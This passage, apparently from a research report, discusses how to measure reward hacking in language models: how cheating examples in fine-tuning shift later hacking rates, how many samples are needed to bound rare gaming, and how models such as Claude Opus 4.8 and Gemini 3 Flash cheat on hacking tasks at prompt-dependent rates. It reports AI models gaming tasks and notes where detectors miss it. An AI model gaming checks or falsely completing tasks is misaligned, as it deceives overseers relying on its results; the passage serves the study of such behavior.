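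In further runs of their number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating among 2,000 fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning, one small Llama model reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. A small Qwen model reached about 19% when the share was 5%, and 45–52% when it was 10% or 20%. So an error in the starting frequency may change only how soon gaming takes over, or it may also change how common gaming becomes.

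Rare behavior is hard to detect by sampling. If none of n independent samples shows gaming, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a ceiling of 1% at q = 0.2 therefore takes about 1,500 clean samples. Ruling out any gaming that a 10-nat budget could make certain takes about 66,000, and a 20-nat budget raises that to about 1.5 billion. This matters in practice because *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Importance sampling can reduce the number needed by drawing rare outputs more often and correcting for the oversampling. But when EleutherAI used it to look for exploits early in training, it underestimated their rates by orders of magnitude.

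A measured rate also depends on both the model and the prompts, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a test of finished models on 23 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks under the baseline prompt, 8.7% under a second prompt and none under the most severe one. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30.4% under the baseline prompt to 69.6% under the second, then fell to zero under the most severe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes the prompts more realistic by taking real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. This method covers ordinary use well, but not situations that users haven't yet brought to a model.

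Tests of single replies can miss gaming that develops over time. In the repeated games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several rounds before they found a hack, and after using it once they almost always hacked again. Measuring a related model is also no substitute for measuring the model itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model with additional reinforcement learning.

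Finally, someone has to recognize gaming to count it. The detectors that Lyu and colleagues used cover only 14 tricks, so their 19 cases are a minimum. The number puzzle avoids this problem because its correct answer is easy to calculate, but few real tasks are like that. To find out how often a model falsely completes a safety checklist, someone would have to inspect the equipment.
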